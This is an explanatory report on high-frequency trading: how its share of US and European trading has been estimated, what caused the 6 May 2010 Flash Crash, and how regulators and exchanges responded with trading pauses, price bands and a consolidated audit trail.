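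### European trading, measured two ways

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, had better evidence. It collected records of 10.5 million trades and 456 million messages, such as new and cancelled orders, in 100 stocks from nine countries in May 2013. *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2014) used these records to measure HFT by two definitions.

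One definition, based on the type of firm, counted as HFT all trading by the 20 groups, out of 394, that the researchers listed as having HFT as their main business. This left out the fast trading desks of investment banks. The other definition, based on behaviour, counted all of a firm's trading in a stock as HFT if the quickest tenth of its changes and cancellations in that stock came less than 100 milliseconds after the order. This included the banks' fast desks, but also any slow customer orders that the same bank handled in that stock. The researchers treated the two results as a lower bound and a likely upper bound.

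HFT made up 24% of the value traded when classified by firm, and 43% when classified by behaviour. Its share of the number of trades was 30% by firm and 49% by behaviour, and its share of the number of orders was 58% and 76%. By both definitions, HFT was a minority of European trading but a majority of the orders sent to European exchanges. In Spain, its share was zero by firm, because no HFT firm was a direct member of the exchange, and 32% by behaviour.

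The 100-millisecond cutoff was also a choice. A 50-millisecond cutoff would have put HFT at 37% of the value traded, and a 500-millisecond cutoff at 60%. Even with complete records for these stocks, the researchers could not determine whether HFT was the majority without first choosing a cutoff.

| Period | Market | HFT share | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | US | 30% | TABB, in Mackenzie | Consultancy estimate |
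| Early 2009 | US | Over 60% | Aite Group | Consultancy estimate |
| 2009 | US | 73%, then 70%, then 61% | TABB, in Mackenzie, Mondo Visione and Malakian | Institutions' volumes, extrapolated |
| January 2010 | US | 50% or more | SEC | Press reports |
| 2012 or earlier | US; Europe | 55%; 40% | Gerig, repeated by the Congressional Research Service | Consultancies and press |
| May 2013 | 100 stocks in nine EU countries | 24% to 43% of value | Bouveret and colleagues | Order and trade records |

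### Why there is no official series

The public record of a US trade shows its price, size, time and venue, but not who traded. Researchers can look for traces of high-frequency trading (HFT), such as small trades and bursts of cancelled orders. But SEC staff, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, warned that a pension fund's execution algorithm leaves many of the same traces, so this method also counts a lot of trading that is not HFT.

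Exchanges know which member sent each order. Nasdaq gave researchers data on 120 stocks, with trades by high-frequency trading (HFT) firms marked, and Gerig used a week of it from February 2010. But each exchange sees only its own trading, and HFT firms do not publish their trades.

Any official count would also need a definition of HFT. The EU wrote one into law in 2014, based on fast connections, high message rates and the absence of human intervention in individual orders. US regulators have considered one, but opponents argued that it would depend on arbitrary thresholds. The European results suggest that the opponents were at least partly right, but a regulator could still pick a threshold, publish it and apply it every year. The yearly figures would show whether HFT was growing, even if people disputed how much of it there was.

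### One side or both?

Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so any estimate of the percentage of trading done by machines also depends on how it counts trades in which only one side used a program.

| Who traded | Trades | Sides taken by programs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two programs | 30 | 60 |
| A program and a person | 50 | 50 |
| Two people | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 110 of 200 |

Programs took part in 80% of these trades and did 55% of the buying and selling. Only 30% of the trades had programs on both sides. A journalist could accurately report any of these numbers as the share of trading "involving" machines, and readers would get a very different idea of the market from each.

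The same problem affects widely used figures for futures trading. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, studied trading from October 2012 to October 2014. It found an automated system on at least one side of nearly 80% of trading volume in currency futures, 62% in equity futures and 38% in agricultural futures. The summary of a 2016 Congressional Research Service briefing presents the currency figure as HFT's share of volume, but the CFTC had counted all automated trading.

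If programs were on at least one side of 80% of trades, they did between 40% and 80% of the buying and selling, depending on how often they traded with each other. For equity futures, the range is 31% to 62%, so the CFTC's count doesn't show whether programs did most of the trading in them, even several years after the Flash Crash.

### Who decided to trade?

SEC staff called HFT "a large subset, but by no means all" of computer-assisted trading. Algorithms of all kinds must account for at least as large a share of trading as HFT does, and probably a much larger one, since they include the algorithms investors use to execute their orders. None of the estimates above measures the share of investment decisions made by machines.

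Suppose a pension fund's managers decide to sell 10,000 shares and hand the order to an execution algorithm. An HFT market maker buys the shares and, seconds later, sells them to a second fund, whose managers had decided to buy and were also using an algorithm. The public record shows 20,000 shares traded. The HFT firm did half of the buying and selling, and programs handled all of it, though people made both investment decisions.

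If the shares pass through two HFT firms on their way to the second fund, recorded volume is 30,000 shares, and HFT's share of the buying and selling rises from a half to two-thirds. The two funds have still exchanged only 10,000 shares. HFT's share of volume partly measures how many times shares change hands between one investor and the next, so it can rise without any investor giving up a decision.

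The statistics support the claim that by about 2009, programs at firms with no long-term interest in a company were the buyer or seller in a very large share of trades in its stock. An investor who wanted to sell quickly would often rely on one of those programs to buy. People often infer from "machines do most of the trading" that machines decide where the money goes, but the statistics are weaker evidence for that.

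### Dating the majority

The date of 2007 or 2008 is an interpolation. If HFT's share rose steadily from TABB's 30% in mid-2005 to TABB's later figure of 61% in mid-2009, it passed 50% around the start of 2008. Using Aite's estimate for February 2009 as the endpoint instead moves the date slightly earlier, to late 2007. Growth was probably uneven. The NYSE's hybrid market began only in October 2006, so the share may have risen slowly before then and quickly afterwards.

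Public data on trading activity are consistent with this account but cannot confirm it. According to the SEC, average daily trades in NYSE-listed stocks rose from 2.9 million in 2005 to 22.1 million in the first ten months of 2009, while the number of shares traded less than tripled. Execution algorithms would also have raised the number of trades.

Algorithms as a whole must have come to account for most trading no later than HFT did, and possibly years earlier. The ESMA study does not clearly show that HFT had become a majority of European trading even by 2013.

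### Who knew, and when?

People who worked in the markets noticed the rise of machine trading, but the general public hardly did until the summer of 2009. *Computer based trading liquidity and trading costs*, a paper for a UK government review, found that the term "algorithmic trading" had become common in the specialist British press from 2005. The term "high-frequency trading" followed only in 2009, after such trading had probably become the majority in the United States. In February of that year, Aite Group told its clients that high-frequency trading firms had been "flying under the radar until recently".

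Wider attention came in July 2009, after a former Goldman Sachs programmer was arrested on suspicion of copying the bank's trading code. TABB published its 73% estimate in a commentary on the case, and newspapers around the world reported it. Later that month Senator Charles Schumer asked the SEC to ban flash orders, which some trading venues showed to selected traders for a fraction of a second before sending them elsewhere. In August Senator Ted Kaufman asked the agency for a full review of how the stock market worked, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing in October.

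Most of the early complaints were about fairness. Mackenzie reported in July that the SEC was examining HFT over concern that it disadvantaged slower investors. According to WatersTechnology's *High-Frequency Trading Special Report*, SEC official James Brigagliano later testified that a fast trader might detect a large order and profit by trading ahead of it. In September, TABB's Robert Iati called critics of HFT "Luddites of liquidity" and predicted that it would dominate other markets too.

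By January 2010 these practices had attracted "intense media coverage and Congressional scrutiny", according to a law firm's note, *SEC's Equity Market Structure Concept Release Highlights Potential New Regulatory Initiatives* (Owens and Nicolas, 2010). On 13 January the SEC voted unanimously to publish its request for comment, which described HFT as "a dominant component of the current market structure". The market's regulator had therefore publicly acknowledged the change almost four months before the Flash Crash.

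The SEC asked whether professional traders' speed made the market unfair to long-term investors, and whether traders should have to leave an order in place for a minimum time, such as one second, before cancelling it. Proprietary firms had largely replaced the specialists and market makers who were obliged to support the market. The SEC asked whether the market had suffered as a result and whether some of the new firms should have similar duties, an issue it had passed over when it wrote Regulation NMS. It also asked for any evidence that the new firms supplied more or less liquidity "during times of stress".

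The SEC had noticed that the market depended on these firms, but it did not yet know how they would behave in a panic. The public could not have told from the volume estimates whether the firms would keep trading, because a firm that stops trading on the few worst days can still have a large share of the year's volume.

The SEC set a deadline of 21 April 2010 for comments on its review of equity market structure, and the Flash Crash came 15 days later. In December 2013, SEC commissioner Michael Piwowar complained that the agency had "effectively abandoned" the review (Flanagan, 2014, *Equity Market Structure Review Takes Shape*).

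## What happened on 6 May 2010?

On the afternoon of Thursday 6 May 2010, the main US share indexes, already down for the day, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was nearly 1,000 points down. One early theory blamed a typing error in an order to sell Procter & Gamble shares, but the E-mini had fallen first. The official account is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The two agencies' staffs published it that September, and the commissioners expressed no view on it. All times here are Eastern. (In quoting the staff report, Kirilenko and colleagues label the 2:32 p.m. start of the big sale as Central time, which would put it an hour too late.)

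### The sale in Chicago

Investors were nervous well before 2:32. Schapiro (2010), then the SEC's chairman, told a Senate committee that the Dow had lost 161 points, or about 1.5%, by 2:00 p.m. People were worried about Greece's finances, the British election and a forthcoming US jobs report. By 2:30 the loss was about 2.5%, and buy orders in the E-mini's order book had fallen from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion.

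At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The staff report did not name the company, but a *New York Times* article quoted by the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) identified it as Waddell & Reed. Barclays Capital supplied the execution algorithm, but Waddell & Reed chose the settings, including the rule to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume regardless of price or time.

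The company had made a sale at least this large once in the previous 12 months. That time, its traders entered some of the orders by hand and used several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. They took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, while the whole sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes. Officials did not explain the change of method, except to speculate that the company had started late in the trading day.

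HFT firms and other intermediaries probably bought the first contracts. The HFT firms built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, near the most they usually held. From 2:41 through 2:44 they sold about 2,000, competing with the program for the same buyers. The E-mini fell about 3% in those four minutes. Arbitrage spread the fall to SPY, which also dropped about 3%.

The worst of the E-mini's fall came in the 15 seconds from 2:45:13. HFT firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were mostly trading with one another. The price dropped another 1.7%, to 1,056, and the remaining orders to buy totaled $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

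At 2:45:28 the CME's computers halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had designed this safeguard, called Stop Logic, to deal with stop orders, which are instructions to sell at the market price once the price has fallen to a set level. In a thin market, one investor's stop order can push the price down to the level that triggers the next investor's, and so on. Stop Logic paused trading in the E-mini when such a chain would have moved the price by more than 6 index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not trade. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction like the one it held each morning.

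When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise. By 3:08 it was nearly back to where it had been before the drop. The timing suggests that the five-second pause helped, although nobody can know how much further the price would have fallen without it. Five seconds is hardly enough for a person to take in what is on the screen, though it is a long time for a trading program.

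### A program that followed volume

Under the 9% rule, the time needed for the whole sale depended on how busy the market was.

| Contracts traded in a minute | Contracts the program sells in the next | Time to sell 75,000 at that pace |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20,000 | 1,800 | 42 minutes |
| 50,000 | 4,500 | 17 minutes |
| 100,000 | 9,000 | 8 minutes |

This is a sensible way to sell on an ordinary day. High volume usually means many willing buyers, and a program that stays at 9% of trading is unlikely to sell more than they want to buy. The rule fails when volume rises for some other reason.

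Suppose the program sells 1,000 contracts to an HFT firm, which resells them to a pension fund that plans to keep them. Volume is 2,000 contracts, and these trades add 180 contracts to the program's sales in the next minute. If the contracts instead pass through four HFT firms before reaching the pension fund, volume is 5,000 and the trades add 450. The pension fund buys 1,000 contracts in both cases, but in the second the program responds as if demand were two and a half times as great.

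Kyle, one of Kirilenko's co-authors, writes in his slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the surge in volume from HFT firms passing contracts around made the program sell faster, which probably increased the sale's temporary effect on the price.

The loop has limits, though. In the second example, 1,000 contracts lead to 450 more, which lead to about 200 more, and the effect dies away. Because the program sold 9% of volume, its sales could keep triggering more sales indefinitely only if each contract changed hands more than 11 times within the minute, or if other people's trading rose too. Other people's trading did rise, because other investors were also selling heavily. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the traders whom the staff classed as long-term sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts on balance. The program sold about 35,000 of these, so over half came from other sellers.

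The famous burst of trading between HFT firms also came too late to explain much of the fall. It ended one second before the pause, so any extra selling it triggered came mostly after the market had turned. The program sold about 2,700 contracts a minute until 2:45, then sold the remaining 40,000 at about 6,700 a minute as prices rose, finishing at around 2:51. The heavier trading from 2:41 to 2:44, when HFT firms traded nearly 140,000 contracts, is a more likely source of the feedback that worsened the fall.

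### Why some shares traded at a penny

The second part of the crash, in individual shares, began when the E-mini was already recovering. Many firms that quoted prices for shares had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far, so that a person could assess the situation before trading resumed. On 6 May, many of these systems stopped at about the same time.

Staff at each firm then had to decide whether to resume trading. They did not know if the prices on their screens were real or the result of bad data. They also worried that exchanges would cancel trades. If a firm bought shares at $5 and resold them at $20, and the exchange cancelled only the purchase, the firm would owe a buyer shares it did not have. Several firms told the investigators that, because everything was falling together, they feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

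Some firms returned with wider spreads or smaller orders, and many left the market. A few had traders quote by hand, but volume in many stocks had risen almost tenfold, and the traders could keep up with only some of the stocks. Dealers who normally filled small investors' orders themselves began sending most of them to the exchanges. Many of these orders were stop orders that the fall had triggered, so they had to be filled at whatever price was available.

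In some stocks, the only bids or offers left for market orders to trade against were "stub quotes". A market maker with a duty to quote at all times could meet it by bidding a penny and offering at $100,000, prices at which it never expected to trade. The duty was still in force, but it didn't give people who needed to trade a usable price. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to a cent within minutes, and buyers in other stocks paid as much as $100,000 a share.

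Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors traded about two billion shares. Over 98% of them traded within 10% of their 2:40 price, which leaves up to 40 million that traded further away. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, were at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening but let many others at badly depressed prices stand, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a report in the futures trade press.

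### What the trading records showed

Kirilenko and colleagues had unusually good evidence on who bought and sold the E-mini. The CME gave the CFTC records of each trade, including the accounts on both sides, the time to the nearest second, and which side's order was already in the order book. The researchers used these records to compare 6 May with the three days before.

Their sorting of accounts by behaviour produced six groups in all.

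| Group | How an account qualified |
|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders | The 16 intermediaries with the most trades |
| Market Makers | All other intermediaries, about 190 active a day |
| Fundamental Buyers | Net purchases for the day of at least 15% of the account's own volume |
| Fundamental Sellers | Net sales for the day of at least 15% of the account's own volume |
| Small Traders | Fewer than 10 contracts that day |
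| Opportunistic Traders | Everyone else, including many arbitrageurs |

The researchers identified the intermediaries using only data from 3 to 5 May and kept them in the same group on 6 May, even if they behaved differently that day. Otherwise, an intermediary that changed its behaviour in the crash would have dropped out of the group, making the group look steadier than it was.

For each second, the researchers related the change in a group's holdings to recent movements in the price:

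*change in holdings = a + b × previous change in holdings + c × previous holdings + the sum of dᵢ × price change i seconds ago, for i from 0 to 20*

Both groups of intermediaries had a negative *c*, which means they tended to sell what they had accumulated. They differed in *d₀*, which describes how they traded while the price was moving. Like traditional dealers, Market Makers bought as the price fell. High Frequency Traders bought as it rose and sold as it fell.

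The researchers then checked whether these numbers changed between 2:32 and the pause. For High Frequency Traders, only one of the price terms changed, and a joint test found no significant change in the pattern as a whole. The Market Makers' pattern clearly changed. The High Frequency Traders also sold about 2,000 contracts before the pause, while the Market Makers kept what they had bought until after it.

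High Frequency Traders as a group kept trading in the E-mini on 6 May. Their share of volume fell from 34% to 29%, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded more contracts than usual. Some HFT firms did stop trading in shares, according to the staff report, but the popular idea that HFT firms in general stopped trading is hard to reconcile with the E-mini figures.

Although they behaved consistently, they could not be relied on to keep buying. On all four days their combined holdings stayed below about 4,000 contracts, and those of the Market Makers below 1,500. On a quiet day such limits go unnoticed, because another buyer soon arrives. During the fall on 6 May, Fundamental Sellers sold over 30,000 more contracts than Fundamental Buyers bought, several times what the intermediaries would hold. Opportunistic Traders bought most of the difference, but only for what Kirilenko and colleagues,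 in slides on the research, call "a massive price concession". These traders could hold larger positions in the E-mini because many were offsetting them by selling shares.

The slides also state flatly that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. They cite a June 2010 survey in which over 80% of US retail financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the day's volatility. The trading records support the researchers on what started the crash, but they are weaker evidence that high-frequency traders didn't make it worse, since firms that follow their normal rules can still deepen a fall by selling into it. Kyle agrees, saying that these firms softened the decline when they bought in the first minutes and worsened it when they sold.

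The fall lasted under 14 minutes, so the statistical analysis could have missed a real change. Prices and holdings also affect each other, and the researchers acknowledge that their equation cannot separate the two effects. All four had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the staff report drew on an early version of their paper, which is partly why the two accounts agree.

### Was the fund's program to blame?

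The staff report traces the crash to the program's selling in a market that was already short of buyers. This explains why the fall began in Chicago and why it became so steep a few minutes after 2:32, but not where the other 45,000 contracts of long-term selling came from or why the E-mini rose while the program sold its last 40,000.

The CME made the second objection soon after the staff report came out. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume during the sale, and that the fund had sold more than half of them while the market was rising. The exchange had an interest in defending its market and a customer's legitimate order, but the staff's own figures support its point about timing. Its percentages are less convincing, because HFT firms had inflated the volume by passing contracts among themselves, which made the sale look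 smaller. The fund sold about 23 times the 3,300 contracts that HFT firms had been willing to hold.

Nanex, a company that sells market data, objected that the fund's program never took a waiting bid. It argued that the program offered contracts for sale and let buyers come to it, so other traders' orders must have pushed the price down. However, Kirilenko and colleagues report that Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the seller's trades and found that half of its orders were market orders, which do take waiting bids. Even if the program had only waited for buyers, it would have used up buyers whom other sellers needed. Nanex was right to point to the HFT firms' selling, but that doesn't rule out the program as a cause.

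Nanex also blamed late data. Some NYSE quotes reached the public feed after a delay but carried time stamps that made them look current. A trader comparing feeds would have seen conflicting prices and might well have stopped trading. The staff concluded that delays were not the main cause, though they agreed that doubts about data influenced firms' actions. Late data would explain the withdrawal from individual shares better than the first fall in the E-mini, which traded on a single exchange with its own feed.

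### Broken arbitrage and one-sided orders

In *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) offer a different reason why a sale of this size did so much damage. Arbitrage normally gives a seller in Chicago indirect access to buyers in New York. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller has only the buyers in Chicago, and the price there has to fall much further to attract enough of them. They find signs that arbitrage between the two markets broke down on 6 May, and show that selling in one venue can then become extremely expensive.

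This seems to contradict the staff report, in which arbitrageurs spread the fall to shares. Both can be true if arbitrage worked for most of the decline and failed at the worst moments. The staff suggested that prices may have been moving too fast for arbitrageurs to supply enough bids. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", and their theory explains the depth of the fall better than its start. The theory still requires a large seller and a reason for arbitrageurs to stop. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen argues for watching this arbitrage link more closely, as an earthquake warning system looks for the first mild waves.

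David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara looked for warnings earlier in the day. A market maker loses money when the people it trades with know more than it does, and one sign of this is that orders come mostly from buyers or mostly from sellers. To measure this "order-flow toxicity", the three researchers divided trading into batches of equal volume and averaged the imbalance between buying and selling over recent batches. If sellers started the trades for 7,000 contracts in a batch of 10,000 and buyers started the rest, the imbalance is 4,000 divided by 10,000, or 0.4.

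They reported abnormally high readings in the hours before the crash. That would help explain why so many bids had disappeared by 2:30, but not why prices collapsed at 2:45 rather than at noon. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko later disputed the result. They found that the measure peaked after the crash, not before it, and mostly reflected how heavy trading was. If they are right, the measure adds little to what was already visible from the volume and the thinning order book.

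### Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, the US Justice Department charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader whom the staff report had not mentioned. Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, using commercial software modified at his request. The charges included spoofing, which means misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel.

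According to prosecutors, Sarao's program placed several very large sell orders at once, each a few price steps above the best offer. If the market rose towards them, the program moved them further up, so they almost never traded. But other traders could see them in the order book and would have taken them as a sign that the price was about to fall. He could then profit from the fall with genuine trades.

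On 6 May he ran this program for more than two hours. His false orders were worth up to about $200 million, and prosecutors said they made up between a fifth and nearly a third of sell orders in the E-mini's visible book. The program changed them about 19,000 times before he cancelled them. The CFTC said he was "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance between sell and buy orders that preceded the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

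His plea established that he broke the law, but not that he caused the Flash Crash. He had traded in this way on many other days without a crash, and on 6 May he turned the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin tested the government's claim using a millisecond-by-millisecond record of the entire order book. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2016), they judge it highly unlikely that his spoofing caused the crash. Their simulations suggest that large sell orders like those the staff had described could have caused a crash in that afternoon's conditions, without any news about the economy.

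Sarao may still have made matters worse by scaring off buyers before 2:40. Kirilenko and colleagues could not have detected this, because their data contained only completed trades and his false orders hardly ever traded. Spoofing may therefore help explain why the market was thin when the fund's program was selling, but it explains little of what followed.

Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner the day after the staff report, said that "there was no one culprit". Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* treats the argument over causes as a distraction, arguing that the fund's order was "large but basically unremarkable". That understates the order, which produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year. Chilton's view fits the evidence best. Even if the fund had sold the same contracts over an afternoon and Sarao had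 stayed out of the market, the firms most investors relied on to buy E-minis at a moment's notice would still have been willing to hold no more than about 6,000 contracts between them.

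## How did regulators and the industry respond to the Flash Crash?

On the evening of 6 May 2010, before anyone knew what had caused the crash, the exchanges had to decide which of the afternoon's trades to cancel. Over the next few years, regulators and exchanges introduced trading pauses, price limits and checks on orders. They dropped most of the proposals that would have required trading firms to keep buying in a falling market.

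### Which trades did the exchanges cancel?

After agreeing on a common cutoff with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, the exchanges cancelled trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices more than 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. In a notice quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *NASDAQ Cancels Trades On 296 Companies* (2010), Nasdaq cited a rule that let it cancel trades on its own initiative and told traders that "this decision cannot be appealed".

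The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a staff report published 12 days after the crash, counts 20,761 cancelled trades in 326 securities, including 227 ETFs. At 2:40 p.m. prices, the shares in those trades were worth $212.4 million. People who bought at the bottom could not have gained more than that, although 24/7 Wall St. wrote that traders would lose "billions of dollars in gains".

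Exchanges usually cancel an isolated mistake if the price is off by 10% to 20%, so the 60% cutoff let a lot of bad trades stand. For a share that traded at $40 at 2:40, the cutoff was $16. An investor whose stop order sold 100 shares at $15.90 got them back, but one who sold at $16.10 was left with $1,610 for shares that might be worth nearly $4,000 again by the end of the day.

In slides for a May 2010 meeting with the CFTC, the SEC (2010) sorted the trades of those 20 minutes by how far the price had fallen. In 1,682 trades, the seller got 50% to 60% less than the 2:40 price, just inside the cutoff. In about 87,000 trades, the price was 10% to 60% below its 2:40 level. The amounts paid imply that sellers in this group received between $107 million and $210 million less than they would have at 2:40. Investors did not bear all of that, because some of the sellers were probably trading firms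 that had bought minutes earlier. The staff thought small investors, who often use stop orders, may have been on the losing side of many of the worst trades.

A 20% cutoff would have cancelled about 23,000 more trades, more than doubling the total, but it would also have taken more bargains away from buyers. In *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, Schapiro (2010) told a House subcommittee that buyers whose trades were cancelled had taken a large risk and received no reward. Smith's article for Kiplinger's, *Will Flash Crash Trades Stand?*, reported that investors just inside the cutoff were "frustrated" and bargain hunters were "seething".

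Cancellations can also discourage buyers in the next crash. On 6 May, some firms had held back partly because they feared that exchanges would cancel their trades. In September 2010 the exchanges stopped deciding case by case which trades to cancel and adopted published thresholds. In an event affecting more than 20 stocks, for example, they would cancel trades at least 30% away from the last normal price.

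### New limits on trading

On Monday 10 May, Schapiro met the heads of six markets and FINRA, and they agreed on a framework for new circuit breakers. The exchanges wrote many of the resulting rules, and the SEC approved them.

| Measure | In force from | Failure it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Single-stock pauses | June 2010 | Collapses in individual shares |
| Published cancellation thresholds | September 2010 | Doubt about which trades would stand |
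| Ban on stub quotes | December 2010 | Trades at a penny or at $100,000 |
| Market access rule | July 2011 | Faulty orders sent straight to exchanges |
| Price bands | April 2013 | Bad trades made before a pause could begin |
| Revised market-wide halts | April 2013 | Halts that a late-afternoon crash could not trigger |
| Regulation SCI | November 2015 | Breakdowns in exchanges' own systems |
| Consolidated audit trail | 2018, in stages | Slow and incomplete trading records |

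Before the Flash Crash, the NYSE already had its own way of slowing trading in a single stock. When a share fell by about 1% to 3% within 30 seconds, the exchange switched it from automatic trading to a slower auction while a market maker on the floor looked for buyers. This happened in about 1,000 stocks between 2:30 and 3:00 on 6 May, and the NYSE had no trades to cancel afterwards. But the switch could not stop trading on other exchanges, and Regulation NMS did not protect the NYSE's bids during the auction, so sellers could take their orders to venues with fewer bids. By mid-May, regulators' staff had not determined whether the slower auctions had helped or done harm.

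Under the new rule, if a stock's price moved 10% or more within five minutes, all markets had to stop trading it for at least five minutes. The exchange that listed the stock then reopened trading with an auction. The rule applied from 9:45 a.m. to 3:35 p.m. It covered S&P 500 stocks at first, then about 1,000 large companies and many ETFs from September 2010, and nearly all listed stocks from August 2011.

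Schapiro argued for pauses on the grounds that trading programs learn from past patterns and may shut down when events don't fit those patterns, whereas people can assess a situation they have never seen. A five-minute pause gives people at trading firms time to assess what is happening, and then lets the programs resume.

The exchanges banned stub quotes, the placeholders at absurd prices that market makers posted to meet their duty to quote both a bid and an offer all day. At least 7,400 of the cancelled trades took place at five cents or less, mostly against these quotes. The staff considered either dropping the duty or requiring realistic quotes, and the exchanges chose the second option. In the larger stocks, a market maker's bid normally had to be within 8% of the best bid in the country. If the best bid was $40, the market maker could bid no lower than about $36.80. However, a market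 maker could meet the requirement with a bid for only 100 shares, so the ban got rid of absurd prices without adding many buyers.

The **market access rule** requires brokers to run automatic checks on every order before it reaches the market. The checks must block orders that exceed the customer's credit limit or whose size or price looks like a mistake. Some brokers had let trading firms skip the broker's checks and send orders to an exchange under the broker's name, a practice called naked access. Schapiro acknowledged that every extra check slowed a fast program.

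The SEC had proposed this rule in January 2010, so the crash added urgency to an existing plan. The rule would probably not have stopped Waddell & Reed's large sale before the crash, because the order was intentional and was for futures, which the SEC does not regulate.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

The single-stock pauses began only after a trade at a bad price had gone through, so one mistaken trade could stop all trading in a stock for five minutes. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee (2011) therefore recommended price bands, known as limit up-limit down. The SEC approved the bands in 2012, and they replaced the pauses in stages from April 2013.

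Suppose a large company's shares have traded at an average of $40 over the past five minutes. The band for such a stock is normally 5% either side of that average, so it can't trade below $38 or above $42. A wave of selling uses up all the bids above $38, and the lowest offer drops to $38, which puts the stock in a "limit state". If buyers take all the shares offered at $38 within 15 seconds, or the sellers withdraw them, trading continues. Otherwise, the listing exchange pauses trading for five minutes and then reopens the stock with an auction. Under this rule, Accenture's fall to a penny on 6 May would have stopped at about $38.

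But the bands move with the price. If a share falls steadily by 1% a minute, its five-minute average is only about 2.5% above the current price, so the share can lose 10% in ten minutes without touching a 5% band. The E-mini fell more slowly than 1% a minute from 2:41 through 2:44, so a share falling at its pace would not have triggered a pause. The bands would have done much more to stop the collapses in individual shares than to stop the earlier broad fall.

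Market-wide trading halts had existed since 1988, but none was triggered on 6 May. They required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow, which was down 9.16% at its lowest point, according to Schapiro. After 2:30 p.m., even a 10% fall would not have triggered a halt, because the threshold rose to 20%. The halts could last up to two hours, partly because reopening trading on the NYSE floor used to be slow. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee thought such long halts might increase uncertainty in an electronic market.

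Under the rules in force since April 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 before 3:25 p.m. halts trading for 15 minutes, as does a 13% fall, and a 20% fall at any time closes the market for the day. The index was down about 8.5% at its low on 6 May, so the new rule would have halted trading, but only close to the bottom, when the E-mini was about to recover or already recovering. But nearly four-fifths of the cancelled trades took place between 2:45 and 2:55, and a halt would have prevented most of them.

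### Exchange systems and the audit trail

Some of the confusion on 6 May came from the exchanges' computers. At 2:37 p.m., Nasdaq stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, the main exchange for ETFs. It did so under Regulation NMS, which allows this when another exchange repeatedly takes more than a second to respond. NYSE Arca denied having had a problem that justified it. After further breakdowns at exchanges in 2012 and 2013, the SEC adopted Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI) in November 2014. It requires exchanges, clearing houses and the largest alternative trading systems to test their systems, maintain backups and report serious failures to the SEC. It does not cover trading firms or most brokers. The SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers in 2023 but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

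The investigation also exposed a weakness in market records. Investors had made more than 17 million trades in listed shares between 2:00 and 3:00 p.m., but no single database recorded the orders behind them. By mid-May the CFTC alone had received more than 307,000 files, with more to come. On 26 May 2010 the SEC proposed a consolidated audit trail, which would record every order, change, cancellation and trade in US shares and options and link each one to the customer. SEC staff hoped to see most of this data in real time.

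The SEC's final rule, in July 2012, gave firms until 8 a.m. the next trading day to report. The committee had called for "a sense of urgency", but the SEC did not approve the exchanges' plan until November 2016. The exchanges started reporting two years later and then replaced the contractor building the system. Brokers began reporting in June 2020, ten years after the crash.

In February 2025, after objections about privacy and security, the SEC told brokers that they no longer had to report individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth to the audit trail. That July, a federal appeals court overturned the SEC's arrangement for sharing the audit trail's costs between exchanges and brokers. At the start of 2026, the audit trail was still operating, but its scope and funding were under review.

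### What did regulators leave out?

None of the measures in the table required HFT firms to keep trading in a crash. Within days of the Flash Crash, Schapiro had noted that professional traders with the fastest access to the market used to have duties in return. In 2011, the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee also complained that firms could profit from making markets in good times without any obligation to do so in bad ones. It asked the SEC to consider incentives or rules that would encourage these firms to quote prices "reasonably related to the market".

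Even so, the committee was wary of relying on duties because, it said, they had never worked well in extreme conditions. The record of the NYSE's specialists in 1962 fits that view. Specialists had also accepted their duties in return for a privileged and profitable position, which competition between exchanges had since largely eliminated. If only one exchange imposed a costly duty, it would lose business to the others. Many HFT firms were also not registered as brokers, so the SEC had less power over them.

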